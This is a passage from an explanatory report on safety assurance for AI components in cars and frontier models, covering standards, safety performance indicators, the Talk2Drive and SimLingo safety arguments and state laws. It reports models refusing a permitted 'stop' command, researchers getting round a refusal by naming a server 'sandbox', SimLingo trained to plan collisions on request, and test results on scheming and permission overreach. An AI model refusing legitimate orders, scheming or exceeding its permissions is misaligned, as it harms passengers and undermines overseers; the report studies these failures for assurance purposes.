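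Buying the second model from another company would probably help, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors even when their makers and architectures differed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found confident errors shared by models from different providers. That comparison used only 46 questions, and some of the apparent errors may have come from flaws in the questions.

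The carmaker can measure how much its detectors' errors overlap on its own recordings. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes two figures for this: the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and the share that all of them do. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, the figures are 2/3 and 1/3. No way of combining the detectors can exceed the first figure, because voting can't recover an object that they all missed.

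Using different sensors provides more independence than using different networks. Gottschalk and colleagues reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more effectively by giving each network a different view of the same object, but not enough to gain the full benefits of independence. Training the networks to make uncorrelated errors also worked, but it made each network less accurate. For the sign reader, the carmaker would do well to base the crossing-traffic channel on radar or lidar and to use a network that isn't derived from the VLM's base model. Radar can't interpret gestures, but a channel that uses it can prevent some collisions that misread gestures would otherwise cause.

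### Clause 14 and data from the road

These arguments depend on assumptions that can stop being true after the car goes on sale. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers this period in about nine pages. Its headings in ISO's contents list include planning and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, field data collection, evaluation of risks found in the field, and countermeasures. The countermeasures include retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment. Abbaspour and colleagues add that the clause requires a way to respond to unacceptable risks.

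ISO 21448 also requires field monitoring, which includes checking whether the estimate of remaining risk made at release was accurate, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). Werling and colleagues describe BMW's version, in which engineers set criteria for immediately shutting down the automated driving function in an area or on a stretch of road if incidents cluster there. They also point out that automated cars may change the situations they encounter. For instance, police officers might start using exaggerated gestures for cars with nobody at the wheel.

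Perhaps few companies have such a process for ISO/PAS 8800 yet. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners, most of them in Europe, for *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*. Some knew the standard, but their organisations largely lacked formal procedures for conforming to it.

For the sign reader, the fleet would meet 3,000 stop signals in 30 days, as many as the carmaker needed for its original test, but labelling them would be difficult. A car that misreads an officer and crosses an empty junction may record nothing unusual. Permanent signs are easier to label, because a map or a later close-up can show that the car missed one. For officers, people have to review recordings, including some in which the VLM reported "no instruction". The carmaker could use a larger model to search for likely encounters, but a model from the same family as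 the VLM might overlook the same officers.

### Two safety performance indicators

UL 4600 links data from the road to the safety case through safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds. The carmaker could write these two for the sign reader:

| | SPI 1: false "proceed" answers | SPI 2: protection by the other channel |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The sign reader reports "proceed" at no more than 1 in 1,000 stop signals | The crossing-traffic network keeps the car out of the junction in at least nine out of ten of these errors |
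| Measurement | False "proceed" answers in the last 3,000 stop signals that reviewers identified | Cases in which the car entered the junction, out of the last 36 false "proceed" answers |
| Alarm | Eight or more | Eight or more |

If the true rate of false "proceed" answers is exactly 1 in 1,000, the SPI 1 count should be about three a month and would reach eight or more by chance in only about 1% of months. If the rate tripled, the alarm would have about a two-in-three chance of going off in the first month. A lower threshold would give earlier warning but more false alarms.

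SPI 2 tests the assumption that the two channels rarely fail together. It responds slowly, because a sign reader that just meets its limit would take a year to produce 36 false answers. The carmaker should investigate individual cases without waiting for the count to reach eight, since one wrongful entry that both channels failed to prevent may reveal the common cause.

### When the provider replaces or withdraws the model

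If the provider releases a new version of the VLM and removes the old one from its website, nothing in the car changes, because the carmaker has its own copy of the old weights. If the licence is Apache 2.0, the carmaker can keep using them, since that licence is irrevocable. Re-approval under ISO/PAS 8800 applies to a modified AI system, and this one has not been modified.

The reason for the withdrawal could still affect the assurance argument. If the provider had found planted images in the pretraining data, the carmaker's test results would be unchanged, but its claim that no dangerous defect remains would be weaker. The carmaker could consider this during periodic re-evaluation under clause 14, provided that it hears about the discovery. Unless a contract requires the provider to notify the carmaker, its engineers may have to find out for themselves. In a UL 4600 safety case, the SPIs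 would probably show no change, because a defect that nothing has triggered doesn't affect the error rate.

Hosted models need more urgent attention. If the provider withdrew the model, the carmaker would notice at once because the answers would stop, and the car would need a fallback that works without them. An unannounced replacement is more dangerous, because the new model might answer in the same format but make different mistakes. SPI 1 could take a month or more to reveal the change. The carmaker could find out sooner by sending the model a fixed set of images every day and comparing its answers with earlier ones.

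The carmaker may eventually want to move to the new version, perhaps because the old one no longer receives fixes. It would fine-tune the new weights on its existing images and then have to decide which evidence it can keep.

| Evidence | After a change of base model |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and the limit of 1 in 1,000 | Remains valid if the car's task and ODD are unchanged |
| Fine-tuning images and labels | Remain usable |
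| Recorded test encounters | Remain usable only if the new model's training data did not include them |
| Measured error rates | No longer valid; the carmaker must repeat the tests |
| Tests of the checker's time limit and message filter | Mostly remain valid |
| Share of errors that the checker catches | No longer valid, because the new model may make different errors |
| Evidence that the two channels fail independently | No longer valid |
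| SPI counts | Start again from zero |

The recorded encounters are newer than the old weights but older than the new version, so the carmaker now has to show that they stayed private.

The fleet could collect fresh evidence by running the new version in the background for a month while the old one continues to advise the car, if the onboard computer can run both. Reviewers could start with encounters where the versions disagree. They should also examine a random sample of those where the versions agree, since two versions from one provider are likely to share some errors.

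### UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 adds requirements for installing the new version and, unlike the ISO and UL standards, is legally binding where governments apply it, including in the European Union. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to *Governable Individuals* (2026), and covers vehicle software updates and the manufacturer's system for managing them.

The manufacturer needs a certificate for its update management system. For each update, it must identify the affected vehicles and software versions, check compatibility, and assess whether the change affects safety or any function covered by the vehicle's type approval. If the change affects an approved function, the manufacturer may need to extend the approval before distributing the update. It must also keep records, protect the update against tampering and inform the vehicle's user. If an over-the-air update fails,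 the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

New weights for the sign reader would fall under these rules even if the program that runs them stayed the same. The approval authority would learn of the change if it affected an approved function, but the regulation sets no error rate for reading gestures. The carmaker's tests and assurance argument have to provide the evidence that the system reads gestures accurately enough. The regulation might not cover a change to a hosted model at all, because the provider could replace the model on its own servers without installing anything in the car.

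## Two published safety arguments for language-based driving systems

The sign reader's VLM always answers the same question, so the carmaker controls everything it receives except the camera images. A car that takes instructions in ordinary language must also handle whatever a passenger says. Researchers published two safety arguments for such systems in 2026. The first, by Feakins and colleagues, covers language models that turn a driver's spoken commands into vehicle control. The second is a safety case for SimLingo, a VLA that drives in a simulator. Both are trees of claims in Goal Structuring Notation, the format that AMLAS uses.

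### Delayed steering and its two causes

Feakins and colleagues begin with a claim about a feature that a language model controls in a stated vehicle architecture and application. They develop the argument for one hazardous event, delayed steering, and consider two causes. The model may be misaligned, which they treat under ISO/PAS 8800, or it may respond too slowly, which they treat under ISO 21448.

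| Branch | What the carmaker would have to show | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment: choosing a model | The model is acceptable both in general and for this use | Methods largely untested |
| Misalignment: evaluation and fine-tuning | Testing and further training keep errors acceptably rare | Incomplete, because the models made repeated errors |
| Misalignment: guardrails | A monitor stops unsafe outputs | Incomplete, because it is unclear how the monitor would work |
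| Latency | Hardware, choice of model and continuous testing keep delays short | Incomplete, because most models were too slow |

Feakins and colleagues left the gaps deliberately, to expose the limits of existing solutions. But "delayed steering" is a poor description of much of what went wrong when they tried out Talk2Drive, the voice-command prototype. One model refused to stop the car, and in another case a model chose a lane change to the left when the driver had asked for the right. A time limit can catch a late answer, but not a quick answer that sends the car the wrong way. In their discussion of the results, they list refusals, actions based on badly garbled speech, actions of the wrong kind and extreme delays as separate failures, and a fuller argument would give each its own branch.

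### Value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as AI behaviour that is "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". Feakins and colleagues note that the standard covers it in only a few short sections, although many developers of general-purpose models consider it essential to safety.

The two halves of the definition can conflict. If a passenger shouts "stop now" while the car is in the fast lane of a motorway, they expect it to stop, but stopping there could kill someone. The definition doesn't specify which half takes priority.

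Alignment is also a very broad concept. A sign reader that mistakes a raised baton for "proceed" departs from the system's expected intent, so the error could count as misalignment as well as a functional insufficiency. ISO says the standard describes safety-related properties that developers can use to build an assurance claim. To use alignment as one of these properties, a carmaker would first have to decide which failures count as misalignment. Feakins and colleagues likewise say that the argument must define what alignment means in its context.

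They match five methods from the standard to techniques that people already use with language models. The last column of this table is this report's interpretation, except for reward modelling, which they describe as generally the provider's work.

| Method in ISO/PAS 8800 | Corresponding technique | Who could apply it to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Tests for harmful capabilities in general, or for failures in the car | Provider and carmaker |
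| Ethical framework | A structured argument that the system is ethically acceptable | Carmaker |
| Value specification | A system prompt, meaning standing instructions in plain text | Carmaker |
| Reward modelling | Further training on human or AI feedback | Mostly the provider |
| Robustness testing | Tests on a well-defined task | Carmaker |

Value specification is the cheapest way for a carmaker to change a hosted model's behaviour, but the model that might misbehave is also the one that has to follow the carmaker's instructions. Feakins and colleagues cite other researchers who compare such guardrails to a fox guarding the henhouse, and say that value specification remains untested in safety-critical settings.

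### The Talk2Drive trial

Talk2Drive uses a program called Whisper to recognise speech. The language model receives Whisper's transcript and a description of the driving scenario, then chooses from scripts such as "stop" and "change lane left". For each of four models, Feakins and colleagues spoke 30 commands into a laptop microphone, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. They compared the chosen scripts with those a simple keyword-matching program selected.

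| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreement with the keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the language model alone | 105 s | 19 of 30 (63%) |

A car at 50 km/h would travel almost 1.5 kilometres in 105 seconds.

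The agreement rates measure how often the models matched the keyword rule, not how often they were right. When the driver said "Please speed up", the rule selected a lane change to the left. All four models did the same, so the comparison counted four agreements, even though the driver had asked only for more speed. When the driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", the rule selected the lane change and GPT-5.2 chose to adjust the speed. That counted as a disagreement, although the driver had asked for both. Feakins and colleagues say the rule is only a consistent point of comparison.

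Thirty commands are too few to rank the models. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 39% to 73% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% to 83% for GPT-5.2.

Some of the most alarming results began with errors by the speech recogniser, Whisper. In one run, the driver asked for the right lane and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the left, but Whisper had returned an empty transcript, so Claude had received no command. The system failed by changing lanes without one, which a few lines of conventional code could prevent. In another run, Whisper reduced a request to wait for an oncoming vehicle to the single word "you". Gemini still chose "stop", which was correct but can't have been based on the driver's words.

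### One refusal

When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The other three models chose "stop". The refusal proves that this failure can happen, and Feakins and colleagues claim no more than that. It is almost useless for estimating how often the failure happens, because one refusal in 30 commands is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 17%. The other models never refused, but their true rates could still be as high as about 10%.

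GPT-3.5 Turbo was the oldest of the four models, but newer models can have the same problem. Ramabadran and colleagues, who had language models drive a Toyota Corolla, report that during development GPT-6 Astra often refused to control the car, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol drove with the same prompts and tools. Astra consistently refused when the prompt told it to trust the tool's output and that output identified a physical vehicle. Telling it that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake only made it refuse sooner. In 16 conversations in which the researchers told it to act without deliberating, it never drove.

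This is also evidence about value specification, because the researchers were trying to correct the behaviour with plain-text instructions. They eventually succeeded with a design that told the models less about the physical stakes and included the word "sandbox" in the control server's name. That was reasonable in an empty parking lot with a safety driver, but it would be worrying in a product, where the model may need to know that people could get hurt to refuse a dangerous request.

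Language models also accept requests they should refuse. In *DriveSafe*, Kumar, Tapwal and Maple (2026) found that six widely used models often failed to refuse unsafe or non-compliant requests about driving. A carmaker therefore can't solve the problem simply by choosing the model that refuses least.

A refusal is at least easy to detect, because it isn't one of the permitted scripts. The carmaker then has to decide what the car should do instead. The keyword rule gave the right answer in this case, so one way to fill the empty guardrail branch could be to have conventional software handle requests to stop and the language model handle vaguer ones, such as "I'm feeling a bit sick". The rule would sometimes stop the car by mistake, such as when someone says "don't stop here", so the car would still have to choose a safe place to pull over.

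### What the delays say about other designs

The delays depend heavily on the test setup. Speech recognition alone took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average, which accounts for most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1.8-second delay.

The language models ran on their providers' servers, so the response times include delays from the network and from the servers' other work. They are weak evidence of how quickly a smaller model would respond on the car's own computer. Feakins and colleagues go too far when they conclude from Gemini's results that models which reason step by step are entirely unsuitable for vehicles. NVIDIA's Alpamayo also produces a written explanation, but an early version responded far faster in the company's road tests.

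For remote models, however, the conclusion still holds. In the Corolla experiment, Ramabadran and colleagues measured the median time between a model's previous tool call and its next motion command. It was 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.5 for Grok 4.6 and 22.2 for Claude Fable 5.1. These models also had to interpret camera images and plan a route, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for Talk2Drive, but they don't suggest that newer remote models are quick enough to steer.

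The danger of a delay of a few seconds depends on what the language model controls. *LLM4AD* (2024), a review that includes Talk2Drive's field tests, describes a language model that writes short programs to change settings such as the target speed, rather than driving in real time. Conventional driving software follows the path. If a request for a gentler ride takes effect three seconds late, the car drives as before for another three seconds. A late lane change is more serious, because a gap that was clear when the driver spoke may have closed. A carmaker could reduce that risk by giving every command an expiry time and having the conventional software check the gap again before changing lanes.

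### SimLingo

The second safety argument concerns a model that drives the car itself. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model developed at the automated-driving company Wayve and the University of Tübingen. It drives in CARLA, an open-source simulator, using only camera images, the car's speed and navigation directions. It first writes a sentence about what it should do and why, then outputs a path and a speed.

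SimLingo began as InternVL2-1B, an open VLM with about a billion parameters. InternVL2-1B combines a pretrained image encoder with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. Renz and colleagues retrained the whole image encoder and adapted the language model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained on 3.1 million samples, or about 215 hours, from a rule-based driver in the simulator.

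A model doesn't learn to follow instructions from ordinary driving data. If every recording of a red light shows the car stopping, the model can learn to stop from the image alone and ignore the words "stop at the light". Renz and colleagues therefore calculated several possible futures for the same scene, such as speeding up, changing lanes or driving into a traffic cone, and paired each with an instruction. They labelled every pair safe or unsafe.

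A prompt setting called the dreamer flag determines how SimLingo should respond to instructions. With the flag on, it should produce the path for any instruction, however dangerous, so that researchers can check whether it understood. With the flag off, it should reject unsafe instructions. The flag was on for half of these examples during training.

A carmaker that used SimLingo would therefore get a model that has learned to plan collisions on request. The carmaker would have to make sure that the flag stayed off and that nothing a passenger typed could imitate it. It could lock the flag but couldn't remove what the model had learned, as with the sign reader's unused ability to translate menus.

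### The safety case for SimLingo

The top claim of the safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Its context statements limit the claim to the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and with other vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Two of the supporting claims concern instructions:

- SimLingo can reject dangerous instructions.
- SimLingo can accept safe instructions.

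For each of these, the safety case's developers wrote a pattern, a reusable template for part of an argument, and filled it in for SimLingo. Other teams could fill in the same patterns for their own systems.

An open-ended instruction can prompt unpredictable or unsafe actions that endanger passengers or pedestrians. To identify these hazards, the developers extended the hazard analysis and risk assessment that carmakers carry out under ISO 26262. That analysis normally covers only hazardous situations, so it is not designed to record that the car should obey a harmless request. The extended version adds "safe events", which are safe instructions and their expected outcomes. Engineers also use the results to identify safety requirements that are still outstanding.

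Having both claims prevents an easy way out. A model that refused everything would satisfy the first, and one that obeyed everything would satisfy the second. Suppose passengers give 10,000 instructions, of which ten are dangerous. A model that rejects all ten but also 2% of the safe ones turns down about 200 harmless requests:

9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200.

Some of those might be requests to stop. In this scheme, refusing "Stop here please" is a failure to accept a safe instruction, which is a better description than "delayed steering".

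The approach requires engineers to label instructions as safe or dangerous, and the right label depends on the situation. "Turn left" is safe at an empty junction and dangerous with a cyclist alongside. Fifty instructions in 200 situations would need 10,000 labels, and passengers will give other instructions too. Renz and colleagues describe how SimLingo responded to several instructions unlike those in its training. When told "I really like my dog", it still chose a valid path. When told to turn right where no road led right, it wavered and went straight on. It couldn't make a U-turn when asked. These outcomes are mostly reassuring, but they are individual examples, and a list of labelled instructions wouldn't have covered them.

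### Evidence for accepting and rejecting instructions

Renz and colleagues report that SimLingo followed 73% of instructions with the dreamer flag on, compared with about a quarter for a version that had learned only the simulator's own commands. This provides some support for the claim about accepting safe instructions but none for the claim about rejecting dangerous ones, because the test counts a path towards a collision as a success if that was the instruction. Renz and colleagues don't report how often SimLingo rejects unsafe instructions with the flag off.

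The criteria were also lenient. A lane change counted as successful if the end of the predicted path was closer to the new lane than to the original route. If the lanes are 3.5 metres apart, a path that moves the car 1.8 metres sideways and leaves it straddling the line would pass. The test also covered only predictions, so the car didn't have to drive the path.

A later and stricter test, *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026), produced far worse results. It placed several driving models in the same scene twice and gave them a different feasible instruction each time, such as turning left or going straight on. It also counted how often a model carried out both instructions, because a model that always turns left would get half of them right without understanding either.

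SimLingo completed 30 of 384 instructions in CARLA (7.8%) and both instructions in two of 192 pairs (1.0%). No other model completed a larger share of the pairs. Wording also affected the results. The researchers phrased each instruction in three ways, and no model completed both instructions in a pair under all three phrasings.

The tasks partly explain the gap between 73% and 7.8%. You et al. used new maps and included requests that go well beyond SimLingo's training, such as parking in a named space or visiting two places in order. The car also had to finish the whole manoeuvre without a safety violation. Under looser criteria, SimLingo's score rose to 49%. The stricter measure is closer to what "accepts safe instructions" should mean in a safety case, because a passenger who asks for a left turn wants the car to complete it.

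You et al. also tested six models, including SimLingo, in six situations where the literal instruction conflicted with safety or couldn't be carried out, and the right response was to refuse or do something safer. The models succeeded in only three of 36 trials, each time by refusing. LMDrive accounted for two of those successes, so SimLingo succeeded at most once in six trials. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the results also depend on the software that connected each model to the benchmark. They still cast doubt on the claim that SimLingo can reject dangerous instructions. The safety case predates this test, and its developers should now revisit that claim.

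General driving results don't settle the top claim either. On 220 simulated routes of about 150 metres each, Renz and colleagues found that SimLingo completed 67% without an infraction, compared with 38% for the best earlier method they tested on similar data. That is a large improvement, but SimLingo still failed to do this on about one route in three. A research team could accept that rate because nobody can be injured in CARLA. A carmaker couldn't make the same claim about a real street, because the context statements about the simulator no longer hold there.

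### The pretrained model inside SimLingo

The two claims about instructions treat SimLingo as a single system. They concern what it does with an instruction, whether the relevant weights came from Wayve's training or from the makers of InternVL2 and Qwen2. Engineers can therefore test the claims without the providers' records, which is also an advantage of Burton's contract.

The pretraining almost certainly matters, though. Renz and colleagues measured its effect by changing the image encoder in SimLingo-BASE, a smaller version without language abilities.

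| Image encoder in SimLingo-BASE | Driving score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| CLIP, pretrained on images and text from the web | 6.87 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained on the ImageNet collection | 2.71 |
| Same type as CLIP, with no pretraining | 0.45 |

Scores on these long routes are low for every system, and 6.87 was the best at the time. The encoder without pretraining might have improved with more driving data, but Renz and colleagues doubted that it would catch up. The full SimLingo uses a different encoder, so these exact figures don't apply to it, but they suggest that much of its ability to interpret a scene comes from images its developers didn't choose.

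As with the sign reader, behavioural tests leave the most doubt where the model falls back on its pretraining. SimLingo presumably did this with the remark about the dog. The developers of the safety case plan further patterns for ambiguous or malicious instructions, which would help with unusual requests, and for conflicting sensor information, uncertainty, explanations and ethical decisions. They don't list evidence from the providers of the underlying models.

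### What each argument needs from the provider

The two arguments differ greatly in how much they rely on the provider, mainly because one concerns closed models on remote servers and the other concerns an open model that its developers could retrain.

| | Voice commands through a hosted model | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Needed from the provider | General safety tests, alignment training and dependable response times | Nothing beyond the weights, for the two claims about instructions |
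| Main assumption | The carmaker can choose, test and guard a model it can't inspect | Engineers can label instructions as safe or dangerous in each situation |
| Evidence most clearly missing | A guardrail that works | A measured rate of rejecting dangerous instructions |

Feakins and colleagues distinguish upstream from downstream assurance and place the provider's work under the choice of model in their tree. They don't specify which documents or test results the provider should hand over, and they leave open what obligations providers and safety engineers have to each other. A carmaker following their argument would know it needed upstream evidence, but would have to negotiate for it without a list of what to request.

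The SimLingo safety case avoids that negotiation but requires more testing. The maker of a voice-command system could also use its claims, since "accepts safe instructions" and "rejects dangerous instructions" apply equally well to a hosted model. Anyone putting SimLingo in a car would need the latency branch from the other argument. Renz and colleagues acknowledge that adding a VLM to a real car increases the delay, and they haven't tested SimLingo in a real car.

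A provider's help would be hardest to replace in identifying what a model refuses to do. Alignment training affects these refusals, and a carmaker can find them only by trying one request after another. Before releasing each new version, a provider could test it on a customer's list of driving commands and report every refusal. This would take minutes for 30 commands like those in the Talk2Drive trial.

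## What frontier AI assurance could take from these standards

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, already publish a good deal about safety. Their safety frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities the developers test for and what safeguards each one calls for. Their system cards describe the risks of individual models and what the developers did about them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also included safety cases in their frameworks. Most of this work concerns catastrophes, such as a model helping someone to build a weapon, so a carmaker would learn little from it about how often a model refuses a request to stop.

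### The debate over borrowing

McDermid and colleagues argue that safety engineers and frontier developers can help each other. They compare a provider's general tests to the safety work on a safety element out of context, which is also done before the maker knows the product, but they consider the idea hard to apply to a general model. They also suggest that providers tell integrators about "deviation classes", the general ways a model's behaviour can go wrong. An integrator using a language model to plan voyages for an autonomous ship, one of their examples, could then work out how each class of deviation would affect the ship. They see promise for frontier developers in the concept of common-mode failure, which could help show whether the same attack would defeat several guardrails.

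In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) discuss the difficulty companies face when they put general-purpose models into safety-critical products such as clinical assistants. The way these models are built can be too complex for methods designed around one context, so the paper looks to research on general-purpose AI for methods that integrators of closed models could use. It builds on the approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which covers narrow and general-purpose AI in the same kind of safety case.

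*Clear, Compelling Arguments* is much more critical of frontier developers, arguing that they use the term "safety case" but little of the method behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers build the case from the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired. AI developers mostly write theirs for release, and argue that their tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not because planes didn't crash in tests. A carmaker using a downloaded VLM has to argue mainly from tests because it has little other evidence. A frontier developer chose the data and training methods, so it can't give the same reason for relying mainly on tests.

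The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence, according to Feakins and colleagues, who reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk. Their reply only partly answers the objection, because a company that has to argue that its system is safe still has a reason to look only for evidence that supports that conclusion.

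Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raise a different difficulty in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, but developers discover what a general model can do only after training it. Lee and colleagues would still use a safety case, but update it continually as developers learn more about the model. The five practices below handle this difficulty fairly well because none of them needs a complete specification of what the model should do.

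### What three state laws already require

Three American states have passed laws that apply to frontier developers: the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315; and New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

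| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

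The transparency report is the closest thing in these laws to information for integrators. It must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. In California and Illinois, a developer can put all this in a system card. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

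Both states define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, and it must also involve weapons, unsupervised criminal conduct or a model that evades control. A sign reader that misreads a baton and causes a fatal collision would fall far short of this definition.

### Written assumptions of use

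A frontier developer that wrote assumptions of use, as the supplier of a safety element out of context does, would have to publish the conditions its test results depend on and state what it claims when a customer meets them. The state laws require developers to state intended uses and restrictions, but a developer could comply by listing "general assistance with text and images" as the use and banning high-stakes decisions without human review. In the terms of Burton's contract, those statements would provide some of the assumptions but no guarantee.

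The page below is for a hypothetical hosted model that accepts images and text. All the numbers are invented.

| Subject | What the developer states | What the integrator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Version | These statements apply only to version 3.1, which will stay available and unchanged for 24 months | Record the version and fix it in the product |
| Input | Up to eight photographs of at least one megapixel, with a question in English, French or Mandarin | Show that the product's own images and questions fit |
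| Form of the answer | Given a list of permitted answers, the model departed from it in 4 of 20,000 trials | Reject any other answer |
| Response time | 99% of answers arrive within 3 seconds, with no limit for the rest | Provide a fallback for late or missing answers |
| Refusals | The model refused 31 of 10,000 harmless requests to operate equipment (list attached) | Test the product's own commands and decide what follows a refusal |
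| Human review | A person checks any answer that could lead to injury | Otherwise, measure the error rate for the task and add an independent safeguard |
| Permissions | The model cannot spend money, change access rights or start machinery without approval | Enforce these limits outside the model |
| Further training | Safety results apply only to the model as supplied | Repeat the attached tests after fine-tuning |
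| Known weaknesses | Unreliable at counting more than five objects; not tested on hand signals | Avoid these tasks or supply separate evidence |
| Defects | The developer lists new defects on a public page within seven days | Check the page and reassess the product |

In an afternoon, a carmaker could compare this page with its plans for a sign reader. The carmaker's images might fit the page's description, but nobody in a driverless car can check the sign reader's answers, and the developer hasn't tested hand signals. The carmaker would then know which evidence it had to produce itself before it designed the car. The National Academies also want developers to evaluate components on qualities besides accuracy, including speed, robustness and transparency.

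Stating that nobody has tested hand signals takes the developer almost no effort. Filling in the rows with numbers takes more, and the developer would be answerable for those numbers. A cautious legal department might therefore write conditions so strict that every customer breaks them. An assessor could spot this by comparing the page with the developer's advertising. If the company sells its model for unattended work, it can't reasonably assume that a person checks every answer.

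### A table that divides the safety work

A frontier developer with a million customers can't negotiate a development interface agreement with each of them. It could instead publish one standard division of the work and negotiate only with customers whose products can injure people. The developer would have to name a responsible party for each hazard, and name itself where it is responsible.

| Hazard | Developer | Integrator |
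|---|---|---|
| The model helps a user build a weapon | Tests for the ability, trains refusals and watches for suspicious accounts | Limits who can use the product and for what |
| The model gives a wrong answer in ordinary use | Reports the kinds of error it has found | Measures the error rate for its own task |
| The model refuses a legitimate order | Reports known refusals for each version | Provides another way to carry out the order |
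| The model exceeds its permissions | Tests how often this happens and with which tools | Enforces permissions in conventional software |
| Fine-tuning weakens a safeguard | Tests which safeguards survive typical fine-tuning | Tests its own fine-tuned version |

Developers already do much of the work in the middle column for their system cards. The new part would be a duty to give integrators the results in a usable form. None of the three laws creates this duty, although the EU AI Act comes close with its written agreements for high-risk systems. An older California law, mentioned in the preamble to SB 53, requires developers to post documentation about the training data of generative AI they offer to the public. That documentation could help show what a model learned from, but it would not help with any row of this table.

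### Lists of what a safety case must consider

Frontier developers already have to deal with a short list of topics. SB 53 names ten that a large developer's framework must cover, among them thresholds for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, outside assessment and internal use of models. The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each one. UL 4600's prompt elements are more demanding because they name particular situations, and a company that sets one aside may have to give its reason. A list of that kind for general models might include these:

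- A customer's fine-tuning removes the model's refusals.
- Instructions hidden in a document reach the model.
- The model recognises a test.
- A monitor has the same base model as the system it watches.
- Employees give the model wide access to company systems before anyone has assessed its risks.
- A new version replaces the old one while products depend on it.

Feakins and colleagues work through a hazard similar to the prompt "the pretraining data contain information about biological weapons", and their example shows what an answer could look like. The data are too vast for the developer to remove all such information, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds a method that has the model reason about its safety rules before it answers. A named person, the risk owner, then decides whether to accept the remaining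 risk, including a side effect of the feedback training, which can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

A shared list would also make safety cases easier to compare. Lee and colleagues observe that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. The list would draw attention to smaller harms too, since some research on safety cases for frontier AI counts only harms above a certain size. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage.

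A list could gain influence without a new law. SB 53 and the Illinois act both require a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice into its framework. If a standards body published a list and a developer ignored it, the omission would be conspicuous in that description. A developer might still ignore the list, since neither law requires it to adopt any particular standard.

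### Indicators tied to claims

Incident reports, which all three laws require, are a poor substitute for safety performance indicators. In California and Illinois, an incident counts as critical if, for example, a model escapes control and someone dies or is injured. By then the claim in the safety case has failed. An indicator should change before that happens, so a developer would have to attach a measurement and an alarm level to each important claim and publish what it will do when the measurement reaches that level.

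Suppose a developer claims that its model, working as an agent, exceeds its permissions in no more than 1 in 100,000 tasks. Each month, reviewers examine 50,000 tasks chosen at random. At the claimed rate, they should find one case every two months on average. They would find three or more in a month only about 1.4% of the time, so the developer could set an alarm at three. If the true rate were ten times higher, the alarm would have about an 88% chance of going off in the first month, but only 46% if the reviewers noticed just half the cases. Since people can't read 50,000 tasks a month closely, another AI model would do much of the reviewing, and the developer would have to check that the two models don't share blind spots.

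An example from Feakins and colleagues shows where an indicator of this kind would be useful. In it, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. The developer may accept the rest as residual risk. But the tests cover only situations the testers built, so the developer needs to count cases of scheming in actual use to learn whether the lower rate holds there.

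This practice is easier to apply to hosted models than to cars. A carmaker has to retrieve recordings from its fleet and work out what each officer meant, while the developer of a hosted model already has the requests and answers on its own servers, subject to its privacy terms. If the weights are open, the developer doesn't see the requests or answers, so only integrators can do the counting.
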